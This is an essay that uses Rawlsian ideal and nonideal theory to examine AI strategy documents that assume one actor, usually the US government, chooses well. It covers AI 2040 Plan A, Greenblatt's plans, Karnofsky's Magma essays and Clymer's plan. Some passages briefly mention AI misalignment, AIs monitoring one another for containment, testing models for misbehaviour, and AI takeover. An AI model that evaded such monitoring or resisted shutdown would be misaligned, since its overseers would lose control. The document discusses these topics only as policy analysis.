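# Ideal and nonideal theory in AI strategies that assume one actor chooses well

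## What ideal and nonideal theory mean

Ideal theory and nonideal theory are two ways of working out what people, governments or other institutions ought to do. Ideal theory is based on the assumptions that everyone will do what the theory requires and that circumstances are good enough to let them. Nonideal theory leaves out one or both of these assumptions. The philosopher John Rawls introduced the terms in 1971 for the study of justice, and most of the literature still concerns justice. But the same choice of assumptions comes up whenever someone gives advice that depends on how other people will behave.

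Advice can assume good conduct from the person advised and ordinary conduct from everyone else. A driving instructor tells a learner to leave a long gap behind the car in front because other drivers brake without warning. The instructor assumes that the learner will keep the gap and that other people drive badly. If everyone drove well, a shorter gap would do. If the learner were as careless as the rest, the instructor might do better to recommend taking the bus. Some recent plans for governing artificial intelligence make the same mixed assumption, with a government or a company in the learner's position.

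### Rawls's two conditions

Rawls drew the distinction between ideal and nonideal theory in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which is about the principles that should govern a society's main institutions. His ideal theory assumes two conditions, set out in Valentini's survey of the later debate, *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (2012). The first is strict compliance, meaning that every relevant agent meets the demands of justice that apply to them. The second is favourable conditions, meaning that the society has developed enough, economically and socially, to make justice achievable. Nonideal theory applies when either condition fails. It covers a country that has the resources for just institutions but whose citizens cheat (which Rawls calls partial compliance), a country whose citizens would cooperate but which is too poor to achieve just institutions, and a country with both problems.

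The reference entry *Ideal and nonideal theory* (2015) quotes Rawls's description of strict compliance, under which everyone "is presumed to act justly and to do his part". This requires less selflessness than the name suggests. Rawls's citizens still have limited altruism and compete for moderately scarce goods, but they follow the rules.

Changing the assumption about compliance can change the right answer even when nobody's values change. Enoch (2018), in *Against Utopianism*, illustrates this with a speed limit. Suppose that safety, convenience and the environment are best balanced when nobody on a motorway drives faster than 110 kilometres per hour. The limit should be 110 if everyone obeys it, but 100 may be better if many people drive about ten per cent over whatever limit is posted. May (2021), in *Why Strict Compliance?*, treats it as obvious that arguments for tax codes, speed limits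 and workplace safety rules should not presume universal obedience, and asks why arguments about justice should be different. Some subjects exist only because compliance is partial. Rawls's example is punishment, since there is nobody to punish in a society where nobody commits crimes.

Rawls nevertheless put ideal theory first. He thought it gave the only basis for understanding the nonideal problems systematically. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether an ideal can guide action in a world that falls short of it.

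### Three contrasts under one label

Part of that argument comes from people talking past one another. Valentini found that philosophers were using "ideal" and "nonideal" for at least three different contrasts.

The practical question behind the contrast between full and partial compliance is what a person owes when others do not do their part. Valentini's examples are world poverty and racial discrimination, which persist largely because citizens and officials will not act on duties they already have. A theory of full compliance shows that these people are falling short, but not how anyone else should respond.

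A separate contrast, between utopian and realistic theory, concerns which facts may constrain a theory. G. A. Cohen, at the utopian extreme, holds that no facts constrain what justice is, and that facts matter later, when people decide which rules to adopt. Rawls accepts scarcity and limited altruism as constraints. Jeremy Waldron would add reasonable disagreement about justice itself, and political realists would add greed, corruptibility and existing structures of power. Apart from Cohen's extreme, the difference is one of degree, and Valentini shows that more realism and less realism both have drawbacks. If justice requires the wealthy to give 60 per cent of their income to the poor, a theorist who takes their selfishness as given may prescribe one per cent, which they might pay but which hides how far short they fall. A theorist who insists on 60 will probably get nothing. Valentini concludes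 that no level of realism is correct in general. Theorists should leave unjust conduct out of their assumptions when they want to measure how unjust a society is, but include it when they want a prescription that will work.

Valentini's last contrast is between end-state theory, which describes a fully just society, and transitional theory, which is about how to get closer to one from present conditions. The transition raises moral questions of its own. For example, it would be wrong to take a quick path to a just society through a civil war, even if it worked.

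These contrasts divide theories in different ways, so treating them as one leads to mistakes. A timetable for disarmament in which every party disarms on schedule describes a route to a goal, but it assumes full compliance at every stage. A constitution with courts and prisons describes a finished order that allows for crime. A planner who calls a plan realistic because each step is technically possible has given no reason to think that anyone will take those steps.

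McPherson and Plunkett (2023), in *Conceptual Ethics and The Categories of “Ideal Theory” and “Non-Ideal Theory”*, argue that political philosophers should stop using both terms. They point out that even Valentini's list leaves out some uses of the terms. Zofia Stemplowska calls a theory nonideal if its recommendations are desirable and achievable for us in our current circumstances, and ideal otherwise. Elizabeth Anderson distinguishes the two by whether they treat ideals as standards fixed outside practice or as hypotheses that experience can test. Scholars also disagree about what belongs to the debate. Valentini includes Cohen's view, but Enoch thinks its inclusion rests on a misunderstanding.

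McPherson and Plunkett think a technical term should mark a real division or make discussion more precise, and that "ideal theory" and "nonideal theory" do neither. They also think the terms mislead. A theorist can have a good reason for assuming full compliance and no reason for assuming, say, that citizens feel no envy, but because both assumptions are called "ideal", it is easy to treat the reason for one as a reason for the other. McPherson and Plunkett considered asking everyone to return to Rawls's definition but decided against it. That would need a critical mass of scholars to go along, whereas a writer who drops the terms gets most of the benefit even if nobody follows.

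The objection is a good one, but it concerns terminology. Each of Valentini's contrasts can still be put as a question without the word "ideal": whether the others will comply, which facts the theorist holds fixed, and whether the theorist is describing an end state or how to get there. McPherson and Plunkett would keep these questions and have theorists state which feature they idealize, how far, and why, which draws the contrasts more finely. They also allow theorists to keep speaking of ideal theory in Rawls's sense if they make clear that they mean that sense. Their argument does count against using "nonideal" as praise, since a plan is not realistic merely because it is classed as nonideal.

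They also warn that a theorist who assumes something wildly infeasible in one respect while insisting on strict feasibility in another should explain why. This warning matters for strategy.

### Abstraction and idealization

That warning depends on the notion of idealization, which people easily confuse with abstraction, a more innocent practice. In *Abstraction, Idealization and Ideology in Ethics* (1987), the British philosopher Onora O'Neill starts from an old complaint, made by thinkers as different as Burke, Bentham, Hegel and Marx, that certain ethical theories are too abstract. She points out that such a complaint can confuse abstraction, which leaves out something true of the case, with idealization, which asserts something false about it, usually something flattering.

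Setting a speed limit can involve both abstraction and idealization. An official abstracts by writing a rule for "drivers" without mentioning their ages or the colour of their cars, and idealizes by choosing the limit on the assumption that drivers never exceed it. If everything the official kept is true, whatever follows from it also holds for real drivers, but conclusions that depend on a false assumption may not. Nobody can reason without abstracting, because no description contains everything, but idealization is a choice. It can be a sensible one, as when physicists calculate with frictionless surfaces, so identifying an idealization does not settle whether it does harm.

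In plans, the line between leaving something out and asserting something false is sometimes hard to see. A ten-year strategy that leaves out elections in effect makes a false assertion if a step in the sixth year requires the second-year government to still be in office, or its successors to keep its promises. The conclusion then depends on no election disrupting the plan. Assumptions about future conduct are also not yet true or false. "This government will choose well" is more or less likely, and a critic can point to the record that makes it doubtful but not to a fact that refutes it. It is therefore an idealization in a slightly looser sense than O'Neill's.

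### One actor complies and the rest do not

A strategy's addressee is the actor it advises. A single-actor idealization is the assumption that one named actor, normally the addressee, chooses well while all others behave as they realistically would. The clearest current example is the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), which assumes that the United States government chooses well.

Enoch notes that a theorist can idealize the compliance of some people and not of others, using criminal punishment as an example. Any theory of punishment assumes that some citizens break the law. But one theorist may assume that officials apply the penalties exactly as the law requires, while another allows for officials who make mistakes, bear ill will or abuse their power. The first theorist idealizes the compliance of officials but not of citizens.

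A strategy that assumes one actor chooses well is not full ideal theory, because the misconduct of others shapes its advice. Perfect drivers would not need to leave a long gap between cars, and a government whose treaty partners were certain to keep their word would not need inspections. Such a strategy is not ordinary nonideal theory either. In Enoch's formulation, the nonideal question is what to do given that people will act as the evidence indicates, violations included. If that applies to everyone, it applies to the actor being advised, so the planner would also have to consider that actor's record and allow for lobbying, fatigue, lost elections and error.

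An obvious reply is that all advice has this form, since telling someone what she ought to do sets aside whether she will do it. Enoch holds that when we ask what "the good guys" ought to do, their own likely failings are irrelevant, while everyone else's are part of the circumstances. For him, we need to establish whose action and whose noncompliance are in question. He would regard the mixed case as legitimate nonideal theory addressed to a particular agent. Wiens (2022), in a review of Ben Laurence's *Agents of Change*, credits Laurence with showing, more strongly, that nonideal theory must identify specific agents who can reduce an injustice and be addressed to them.

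This seems right for a single piece of advice, but a strategy is a sequence of recommendations. Its writers recommend a first move, describe how rivals react, recommend a second move in response, and by the third are treating the first as a fact. "You ought to leave a gap" involves no forecast about the learner, but "Since you have left a gap, you have time to check the mirror" relies on the learner having left one. The idealization enters when the planner goes from recommending that the addressee act well to assuming it as a basis for the next recommendation.

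Rawls (1999) set a precedent in *The Law of Peoples* by extending his theory from one society to the relations among many. His good parties are "well-ordered peoples", which include liberal democracies and "decent" peoples. Decent peoples are not liberal, but they respect human rights, give their members some say in political decisions and do not attack others. The remaining societies fall short in ways that mirror the two conditions of his 1971 theory. Outlaw states refuse to comply with a reasonable law of peoples and treat their own interests as reason enough for war. Burdened societies face historical, social or economic circumstances that make a well-ordered regime difficult or impossible.

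Rawls first works out the rules that well-ordered peoples would keep among themselves, and then considers how those peoples should act towards outlaw states. They may go to war only in self-defence, never for wealth or power. In war they must distinguish the enemy's leaders from its soldiers and civilians, and respect the human rights of all of them as far as possible. Their long-run aim is to bring every society to honour the law. They can set up a common forum to expose abuses, but Rawls doubts that criticism will be enough by itself, so they can also withhold economic assistance from outlaw regimes and keep them out of cooperative arrangements. Throughout, the well-ordered peoples keep the rules and do not fight one another, while the outlaw states break them. Rawls leaves the success of these measures to political judgement and partly to luck, on which he thinks philosophy has little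 to add. The book is thus a precedent for the form of a single-actor plan, but offers little help with the plan's forecasts.

Rawls and a planner who writes for the United States government also advise different kinds of recipient. Rawls advises a kind of society, and a society belongs to that kind partly because of how it behaves. He holds that a liberal society that fights for riches or empire no longer honours the law of peoples and becomes an outlaw state. He knows that so-called liberal societies sometimes do fight for such things, and comments in a note that this "only shows they may act wrongly". He does not apply the test strictly, since he calls the American fire-bombing of Tokyo and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki very grave wrongs without excluding the United States from the well-ordered peoples, and he allows that a people with "somewhat dirty hands" may still have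 the right to defend itself. Still, when a well-ordered people goes badly enough wrong, it leaves the class that Rawls was advising, and his advice to that class stands. The planner cannot set a bad choice aside in this way, because the United States government will still be the United States government after it has chosen badly.

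## How AI strategy documents assume that one actor chooses well

Among the strategies that advise the United States government about AI, *AI 2040: Plan A* is unusually open about assuming that the government will act well. The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, published it on 9 July 2026. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, forecast that developers would race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, and that the race would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The new scenario describes what the group thinks should happen instead. In the release announcement, *AI 2040*, the team explain that they chose "Plan A" because the scenario is a recommendation and not a prediction, and "2040" because the American and Chinese governments in the story delay superintelligence from 2030 until that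 year.

Thomas Larsen led the work. His five co-authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, who used to work at OpenAI, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. They tell the story year by year over 90 pages, with more than a dozen supplements on topics such as verification and economics.

### From the 2028 election to the 2040 handover

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the scenario chapter by chapter for business readers. In 2027 Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. By 2028 AI is the biggest election issue, and the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. The president who takes office in 2029 faces an approaching intelligence explosion, in which AI progress becomes very fast because AI systems do the research that improves AI. If the government does not intervene, AI takes over coding in early 2030 and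 superintelligence follows about a year later.

Instead, the president says that the "mad race" has to stop and asks other governments to help slow it down. China accepts. Its leaders have been debating the same dangers, including unemployment, social upheaval and AI that nobody controls, and they also fear what the United States might do to them if it reached superintelligence first.

The two governments do not trust each other, so they agree only to things they can check. The owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare their purchases and sales of AI hardware. Analysts from many countries compare the declarations, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites. Meanwhile everyone stops training new models, though customers can still use existing ones. By the end of the year each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about one per cent of its computing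 power (compute). By then most of the world has joined the arrangement, which is called the Consortium.

Research restarts in 2030 under four principles:

- *Buy time.* Countries slow down whenever they need to in order to be confident of safety, and they do not allow an intelligence explosion.
- *Total research transparency.* Developers publish almost everything about how they train their most advanced models. What customers do with the models stays private.
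- *Diffuse AI broadly.* No company or country keeps a monopoly. Because methods are public and progress is slower, dozens of companies in many countries catch up.
- *Reversibility.* If the deal collapses, the world should return to roughly where it stood before. The Consortium therefore favours progress through larger training runs over progress through better algorithms, since a government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall an algorithm that has spread.

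Kokotajlo ranks these roughly in the order listed in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks that slowing down and publishing the research would by themselves achieve much of the goal of spreading AI widely.

The Consortium lets each country regulate its own companies rather than acting as a world regulator. Because research is public, other countries can see regulatory decisions they dislike. One critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, cites a passage in which Chinese regulators approve a training method that alarms their American counterparts. The president telephones Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten and shout, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critic objects that this makes the "deal" only a transparency mechanism and leaves the outcome to bargaining power. Kokotajlo describes the deal in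 much the same way but does not consider this a fault. He says the countries have fundamentally agreed that they can see what the others are doing, and they argue about the rest case by case.

Between 2030 and 2035 the Consortium allows AI to improve up to the level of top human experts. The economy grows by about 50 per cent in 2032, and the government pays every American adult a dividend from the fees it charges for compute and robots. In 2035 AI matches the best experts in every field, and the countries pause there. They use very large numbers of these systems to work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI's goals to match what people intend. Until they solve it, they rely on containment, with AIs from different developers monitoring one another and teams constantly testing the defences. In Kokotajlo's account, the pause can go on indefinitely if alignment proves harder than they hoped.

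In the new scenario, the handover to AIs comes in 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to the scenario, explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Once everyone is very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over such things as the use of nuclear weapons, while elected and unelected leaders go on making day-to-day policy. If a leader tried to launch missiles for no reason, the AI would refuse. Development towards superintelligence then resumes. In Hamamoto's summary, the handover continues until humans could no longer shut the systems down if they wanted to. Even so, the team describe the plan as working "albeit imperfectly and only in the nick of time".

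### Mutually assured compute destruction

If a deal of this kind collapses, the race restarts with far more compute than before, because the world keeps building data centres while the deal is in force. In Kokotajlo's illustration, the leading developers are a year away from superintelligence in 2029, but after several more years of construction they might be a month away by 2033. A failed deal could then leave the world with less time to react than no deal would have.

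The proposed remedy is for the United States and China each to be able to disable the data centres the other builds after the deal, so that those data centres do not survive its collapse. This is called mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

They propose two ways of arranging it and would use both. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new chips. Or each could build its new data centres in a third country where its rival has the military advantage. China might build in Canada, for example, and the United States in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese sites, and the Chinese would presumably wreck their own chips to keep them out of American hands. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed. Kokotajlo is not attached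 to these particular countries and expects that some government would welcome the investment and influence.

Using foreign soil is meant to limit escalation. A missile aimed at a data centre in northern Virginia could start a general war, whereas seizing a building in Mongolia would destroy machines and probably kill few people. Kokotajlo wants the destruction to be costly enough that nobody would resort to it lightly, but separate enough from each country's homeland that it helps countries avoid a world war instead of triggering one.

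The arrangement deters cheating, because a government that breaks the rules must expect to lose its own new compute. It also serves as insurance when nobody has cheated. A war over Taiwan might end the inspections for reasons unrelated to AI, and destroying the new data centres would still take the world back to something like 2029.

The deterrent works only if each side believes in advance that the other would carry out the threat, while the insurance needs only that somebody does. Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, suggested to Kokotajlo that America's willingness to punish China depends on how much America would lose when China retaliated. He replied that the loss would be significant from the start and would grow. That growth makes cheating more expensive every year, but also makes it more expensive to punish. The threat therefore depends partly on American resolve, which the scenario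 takes as given. If Chinese leaders are supposed to respond realistically, they will also judge realistically whether an American president would sacrifice that much of the economy over a violation.

### What the authors stipulate and what they predict

A stipulation is something a scenario assumes without arguing that it is likely. The two people most closely associated with explaining Plan A describe its stipulation differently.

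In Alexander's simpler version, America has some extra foresight and determination and "makes only good choices", while all non-Americans behave naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when they have a reason to. He says elsewhere in the post that America is wise "by narrative fiat" but that its rivals have to behave believably. On this account, the stipulation covers everything America does.

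Asked by 80,000 Hours how to separate the scenario's ideal parts from its concessions to feasibility, Kokotajlo admitted that the team could have been clearer and pointed to a supplement called "Plan A assumptions". He said that everything in the scenario is a prediction except the key recommendations, so the rest describes what the team thinks would happen if governments carried those recommendations out. Hamamoto reports the same division on the scenario's front page, where implementing Plan A is the recommendation and the effects that follow are forecasts.

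Kokotajlo's rule fits the text better, as the dividend shows. In 2032 the scenario's government pays each American adult $45,000 and people abroad an average of $1,200. The authors call the gap a concession to political reality. Kokotajlo says he would want foreigners to get much more and, in the long run, an equal amount. An America that made only choices the authors consider good would pay people abroad more. Their America does the things on the list and is otherwise about as generous as they expect a real government to be.

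Kokotajlo concedes that there are too many grey areas to go through. One is how the good choices last. The deal begins in 2029 and the handover comes in 2040, with at least two presidential elections in between, and each new administration has to keep foreign inspectors in American data centres and hold companies below a ceiling they could exceed. Alexander acknowledges that a reader might especially doubt the middle years, when the country has to share out enormous wealth sensibly. His "excuse" is that AI forecasters and advisers, by then very capable and widely trusted, help voters and politicians see which policies will work. If that explanation holds, good conduct in the 2030s is partly an effect of the plan and counts as a forecast. It doesn't explain good conduct in 2029, which remains a stipulation, though the plan does describe public alarm that might make a president consider it.

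The scenario is meant to forecast China's conduct throughout. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably do not take the loss of control over AI very seriously at present and believe that time is on their side, and that they will not want a deal while both remain true. He expects they may change their minds, either because incidents alarm them or because they realise that America's advantage in compute will keep it ahead. When Rodriguez asked which side was less likely to end up wanting a deal, Kokotajlo said it was probably the United States, because the country in the lead is more inclined to think that things are fine. The scenario thus stipulates American consent, which Kokotajlo, its best-known author, considers harder to get than China's.

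The plan also assumes that China will cheat if it can and that some compute will remain hidden. It argues, based on a good deal of modelling, that a secret project with so little compute could not overtake the open projects for roughly a decade. This estimate is part of the reason the plan aims to finish within ten or fifteen years.

Treating a claim as a forecast does not make it a good forecast. Hamamoto reports criticism from James Pethokoukis, a policy analyst at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, who doubts that there is a realistic scenario with 50 per cent growth in one year that "isn't really science fantasy". The authors say that they are unsure of their economic figures and confident only that AI will transform the economy. If Pethokoukis is right, their prediction is wrong, and they cannot defend the number by saying that Plan A is a recommendation. Separating forecasts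 from recommendations helps critics see which kind of objection is relevant.

Since publication, the team has reconsidered which good choices to recommend first. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than rivalry with China does. Kokotajlo largely accepts a version of this criticism. He now thinks the scenario conceded too readily that the United States will not regulate its own companies until China does the same. In August 2026 the team published tentative proposals in which the idealized actor, the United States, starts at home and invites China to follow, acting alone for a while.

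### Plans B, C, D and S

In the scenario, Plan A is one branch of a decision in 2029. The four alternatives differ in who acts and how much political will those actors have.

Plan D is what happens if nobody acts, and it requires no political will. American companies race one another through the intelligence explosion at close to full speed and spend a small share of their resources (by definition at least one per cent) on safety. The president promises light regulation and says the country must beat China.

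In Plan C, the leading company gives up some of its lead to spend more time on safety. In the scenario written for it, a president promises strong regulation but spends a year in failed talks, and the company then reluctantly pauses until competitors begin to catch up. A supplement by co-author Eli Lifland describes a variant, C+, in which the government imposes the slowdown through domestic regulation. In both versions, nobody is willing to slow down by more than the lead over China allows, and that lead is estimated in months.

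Plan B requires a great deal of political will, but of a hostile kind. The US government merges the main American developers into a single project under the president's control and sabotages China's programme to widen the gap. It is then supposed to use the time gained to slow down and work on safety. The authors worry that a real government would carry out the sabotage but not the slowdown.

Plan S is a shutdown. A new president says that "what we need is for nobody to build god" and seeks a worldwide moratorium, and China agrees. Existing models keep running, but countries stop trying to build more capable ones for at least several years. The plan needs as much international cooperation as Plan A, along with a willingness to do without better AI in the meantime. The authors are sympathetic to it and think it might even be better than Plan A. They recommend Plan A because they expect a shutdown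 agreement to eventually collapse, with less safety research completed than under Plan A.

Lifland estimated how long the dangerous period, from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over, would last under each plan. He put it at about six years for Plan A, two or three for Plan B, a year and a half for C+, and roughly a year for Plans C and D. He says he is not confident in the exact numbers, but the gap between Plan A and the others is large.

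That gap comes from a fairly small number of decisions. Kokotajlo says that in the authors' sketches of Plans B, C and D the governments may negotiate, but the talks fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance. China behaves with the same mixture of fear and self-interest in every branch. Whether the outcome is a verified slowdown or a failed negotiation followed by a race depends largely on whether an American president will allow Chinese inspectors into American data centres, a kind of choice the authors decline to predict. Even a reader who finds the scenario's America implausible can get some value from comparing the branches, because they show which choice the authors think matters most.

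### Greenblatt's ladder of political will

The lettered plans had a precursor in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, which Greenblatt, of the research organisation Redwood Research, published in October 2025. An AI system is misaligned when it does not share the aims its developers intended. Greenblatt asked what the best plan would be at each level of political will, ranking the levels from highest to lowest.

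At the top is his Plan A, in which governments care enough to make a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race and allows a slowdown of perhaps ten years. His Plan B needs only the US government, which treats a longer lead for American companies as one of its top few national security priorities, possibly for reasons other than misalignment. The country can then spend one to three years on the problem. His Plan C needs only the leading company, which has a lead of two to nine months over less careful competitors and is willing to spend much of it on safety.

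In Plan D, even the leading company does not take the problem very seriously in practice. Between ten and thirty of its employees do, and they have enough influence to get about three per cent of its compute for safety work. Greenblatt also allows for a worse case, Plan E, in which almost nobody makes an effort.

Greenblatt's plan letters do not match those of *AI 2040* exactly, although the two sets of plans are similar. His Plan B is about gaining time for American companies in general, while Plan B in *AI 2040* is specifically about sabotage. *AI 2040* also starts from the choice it favours and works out what would follow, whereas Greenblatt takes each level of political will as given and asks what is worth doing with it. His readers can therefore use the plans that fit the level they expect.

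He still needs some idealization at most levels. In Plan C he assumes that the company not only wants to spend its lead sensibly but functions well enough as an institution to do so. In Plan D he assumes that the small group of employees uses its share of the compute on the right problems. As the will diminishes, the actor assumed to choose well shrinks from a group of governments to a few colleagues, who have to take everyone else's behavior as given.

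### A careful company called Magma

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a series of essays asking what people should do if transformative AI arrived very soon, in a world otherwise much like that of 2022. He called this approach "nearcasting", and by transformative AI he meant AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The essays centre on Magma, a fictional AI developer whose name he borrowed from an earlier report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra.

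Magma has reason to think it can build transformative AI within about a year. It is cautious, but less cautious developers are close behind. Karnofsky says Magma must balance the risk that deploying its system may cause a catastrophe ("action risk") against the risk that somebody more reckless may cause one if it holds back ("inaction risk"). The first essay, *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, is about how Magma could make its system safe in the time available, for instance by using AIs to check other AIs and by testing how its models behave when they have an opportunity to misbehave.

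In a sequel on deployment, Karnofsky added a well-meaning international watchdog, which he called IAIA by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and considered what it and Magma could do about incautious developers. He wrote these essays before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and no developer is now in quite Magma's position. The essays are an early example of this kind of strategy document. Karnofsky takes Magma's caution as given but treats its competitors and its deadline realistically.

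Josh Clymer, another AI safety researcher, reused the name Magma in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (January 2025), where he asked what his strategy would be if he were in charge of a responsible AI company. Magma's main goal is to reduce the risks from AI, including AI that other companies build, so it does not need to build superintelligence itself. Clymer counts several outcomes as success. Magma might produce AI systems trustworthy enough to take over safety research from its human staff, or help bring about a long coordinated pause. It might even give up its position at the frontier, if that would reduce the danger more than staying.

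For the period before that, Clymer thinks Magma should scale up its models aggressively until they substantially speed up its own research. Until then, it should spend most of its safety budget on preparation, such as improving its security, learning how to get useful safety research out of AI, and making the risks better known. He wants the careful company to keep pace because he assumes that the others will keep racing. If he had assumed a more cooperative industry, the same good intentions would have led to different advice. Like the learner driver who leaves a gap, Magma is responding to other people's recklessness, though it does so by going faster.

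### AI ideal governance

These documents all assume that some actors behave badly, but an older agenda also made room for theory in which nobody does. *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who directed the Governance of AI Program at Oxford, divides the field into three areas. "The technical landscape" covers what AI can do and how fast it is improving. "AI politics" covers how companies, governments and publics will compete and bargain over it. "AI ideal governance" covers what institutions people would build if they could cooperate sufficiently, including which values those institutions should serve and how to design them.

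AI ideal governance comes close to assuming full compliance in Rawls's sense, because it assumes away the failures of cooperation that make up most of AI politics. Dafoe did not expect cooperation to come easily. He separated ideal governance from politics so that people could think about what they should cooperate to build before knowing whether they would cooperate. The strategies above take their goal from something like ideal governance but give the task of reaching it to one actor, who has to deal with everyone else as AI politics describes them.

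| Document | Actor assumed to choose well | For how long | In which respects | Actors treated realistically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040*, Plan A | US government, through several administrations | 2029 to 2040 | Offers China a deal, admits inspectors, keeps to the four principles and the 2035 pause | China, other states, and the US government outside the main recommendations |
| *AI 2040*, Plan S | US government | From 2029, for at least several years | Seeks and keeps a worldwide moratorium | China, other states and secret projects |
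| *AI 2040*, Plan B | US government | Two to three years | Spends the time it gains through sabotage on safety | China, which retaliates |
| *AI 2040*, Plans C and C+ | Leading company (C) or US government (C+) | Months | Gives up part of a lead | Competing companies and China |
| *AI 2040*, Plan D | Nobody | Not applicable | None | Everyone |
| Greenblatt's Plans A to E | From cooperating governments (A) down to ten to thirty employees (D) and nobody (E) | About ten years (A), one to three years (B), months (C) | Uses the available political will competently | Everyone whose will falls short |
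| Karnofsky's Magma essays | One company, and in the sequel a watchdog agency | From about a year before transformative AI through its deployment | Weighs the risk of acting against the risk of waiting, and tests its systems carefully | Less careful developers |
| Clymer's plan | One company | From the present until a safe handover to AI, a long pause or its own exit | Puts reducing the total risk ahead of winning | Other developers, who keep racing |
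| Dafoe's AI ideal governance | Everyone | No set period | Cooperates enough to build good institutions | Nobody, since AI politics covers this |

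## The case for assuming that the actor being advised will act well

The AI Futures Project team assume that the United States government acts well, though they consider this unlikely. The best defence of this assumption is that they are advising the government, and advising an actor is different from predicting what it will do.

A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking knows that most attempts to quit fail. An insurer setting the patient's premium has to allow for that, because its costs depend on what the patient actually does. But the doctor can set it aside when deciding what to recommend. If quitting would be best for the patient, the advice to quit is good even if the patient will probably ignore it.

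Advisers could never say anything useful if they had to start from a prediction of what their listeners would do. Advice to do what a listener was already going to do would be pointless, and any other advice would contradict the prediction. *Utopophobia*, by the political philosopher David Estlund (2014), quotes Rousseau's complaint that critics who kept telling him to propose what could be done might as well have told him, "Propose doing what is done."

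Some government planners already separate describing possible futures from choosing policies. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties about AI into five possible futures. It leaves out anything the British government might do in response, because officials are meant to test policies against these futures. The AI Futures Project instead includes the choices it recommends, so neither group predicts what the actor it advises will do.

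Kokotajlo acknowledged on a podcast from the legal-affairs site Lawfare in August 2026 that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". He also told the news site Axios that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good" to an audience that will probably not listen. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the remark in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, among dozens of responses to the plan.

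A strategy is harder to defend in this way than a single piece of advice, because its later steps rely on the addressee having taken the earlier ones. Estlund suggests an answer when he points out that some duties come as packages. A doctor ought to make an incision and sew it up, but it does not follow that she ought to make the incision even if she will not sew it up. A planner can likewise recommend a whole sequence as one package, such as making the deal, admitting the inspectors, and continuing to admit them after the next election. This recommendation includes no forecast of what the addressee will do. But it gives no guidance to a government that will carry out only part of it. Philosophers discuss this difficulty through the case of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept a task and complete it but would not complete it.

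### What people will not do and what they cannot do

A common objection to Plan A is that no American president would ever let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Most moral philosophers accept that "ought implies can", so a president who cannot do this has no duty to do it. The objection therefore works only if "would never" means "cannot".

In *Precis of Utopophobia*, Estlund (2020) argues that a person may be able to do something even if they will never do it. He writes that he is never going to dance like a chicken during a lecture, but he could easily do it. Estlund (2014) also argues that an action does not get more difficult as it gets less likely. Even if the probability of his dancing were zero, it would not follow that he was unable to dance.

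Estlund then considers people who say that they cannot bring themselves to do something. His example is Bill, who dumps his rubbish instead of taking it to the kerb and pleads that he is too selfish to do otherwise. Bill has no phobia or compulsion and could easily carry the bag, so Estlund thinks it would be silly to let him off. If everyone were as selfish as Bill and gave the same excuse, Estlund would answer each of them the same way. A senator who says that Washington could never bring itself to admit Chinese inspectors is making the same excuse on behalf of a government.

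Estlund also distinguishes a duty to act from a duty to get someone else to act. For example, a school may expect a teenager to arrive on time even though his parents know he will spend too long in front of the mirror whatever they do. The parents may protest that the rule is impossible, but it requires their son to be punctual, which he could be, and doesn't require them to make him punctual.

The same distinction applies to governments, because they consist of many people. If an agreement with China took the form of a treaty, two thirds of the senators present would have to approve it. A president might be unable to get those votes, even though each senator could vote yes. The agreement might then be impossible for the president but possible for the government as a whole, so an adviser needs to be clear about which of them the advice is for.

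Estlund developed these arguments to defend theories of justice, and he says that they do not defend practical proposals. A philosopher who hears "people will never do that" can reply, "I never said they would", but a planner usually cannot. Estlund accepts that the chance of success affects whether a practical goal is sensible, and he calls an action plan with false premises about people's likely behaviour "unsound and sometimes dangerous". He allows that treating people as if they will behave better can sometimes improve them, but thinks that even then the probabilities should guide what we do. The AI Futures Project seem to agree that likelihood matters, since their launch post calls Plan A "plausible enough to aim for". Estlund's arguments can support the claim that the American government ought to do what the AI Futures Project recommend, even if it never will, but they do not show that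 anyone should write a detailed plan on the assumption that it will.

### A target and a floor

One reason to write a plan that assumes its actor will act well is that people need to know the final goal before they can judge the next step. A. John Simmons makes this argument in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). Following Rawls, he holds that policies for an unjust world should be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective, where "effective" means helping to reach a fully just society in the end. A reform that removes one injustice may be a bad policy if it makes that society harder to reach, and a reformer who doesn't know the goal cannot tell whether it does. Wiens (2014), who criticizes this view, describes it as treating ideals as targets to approach, "if only by incremental steps".

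Plan B in *AI 2040* is an example of a step that might lead away from the goal. Lifland estimates that sabotaging China's AI programme would gain more time for safety work than a modest slowdown at home. But if the goal is a verified agreement with China, sabotage would probably make it harder to reach, because Chinese leaders would have more reason to distrust American promises.

Amartya Sen disputes the need for a target, since people can often compare two options without knowing the best one. But even if Simmons is right, he justifies only part of what the AI Futures Project does. He gives planners a reason to describe a good outcome, but not to assume that every step towards it is politically possible, because political possibility is one of his tests for each step.

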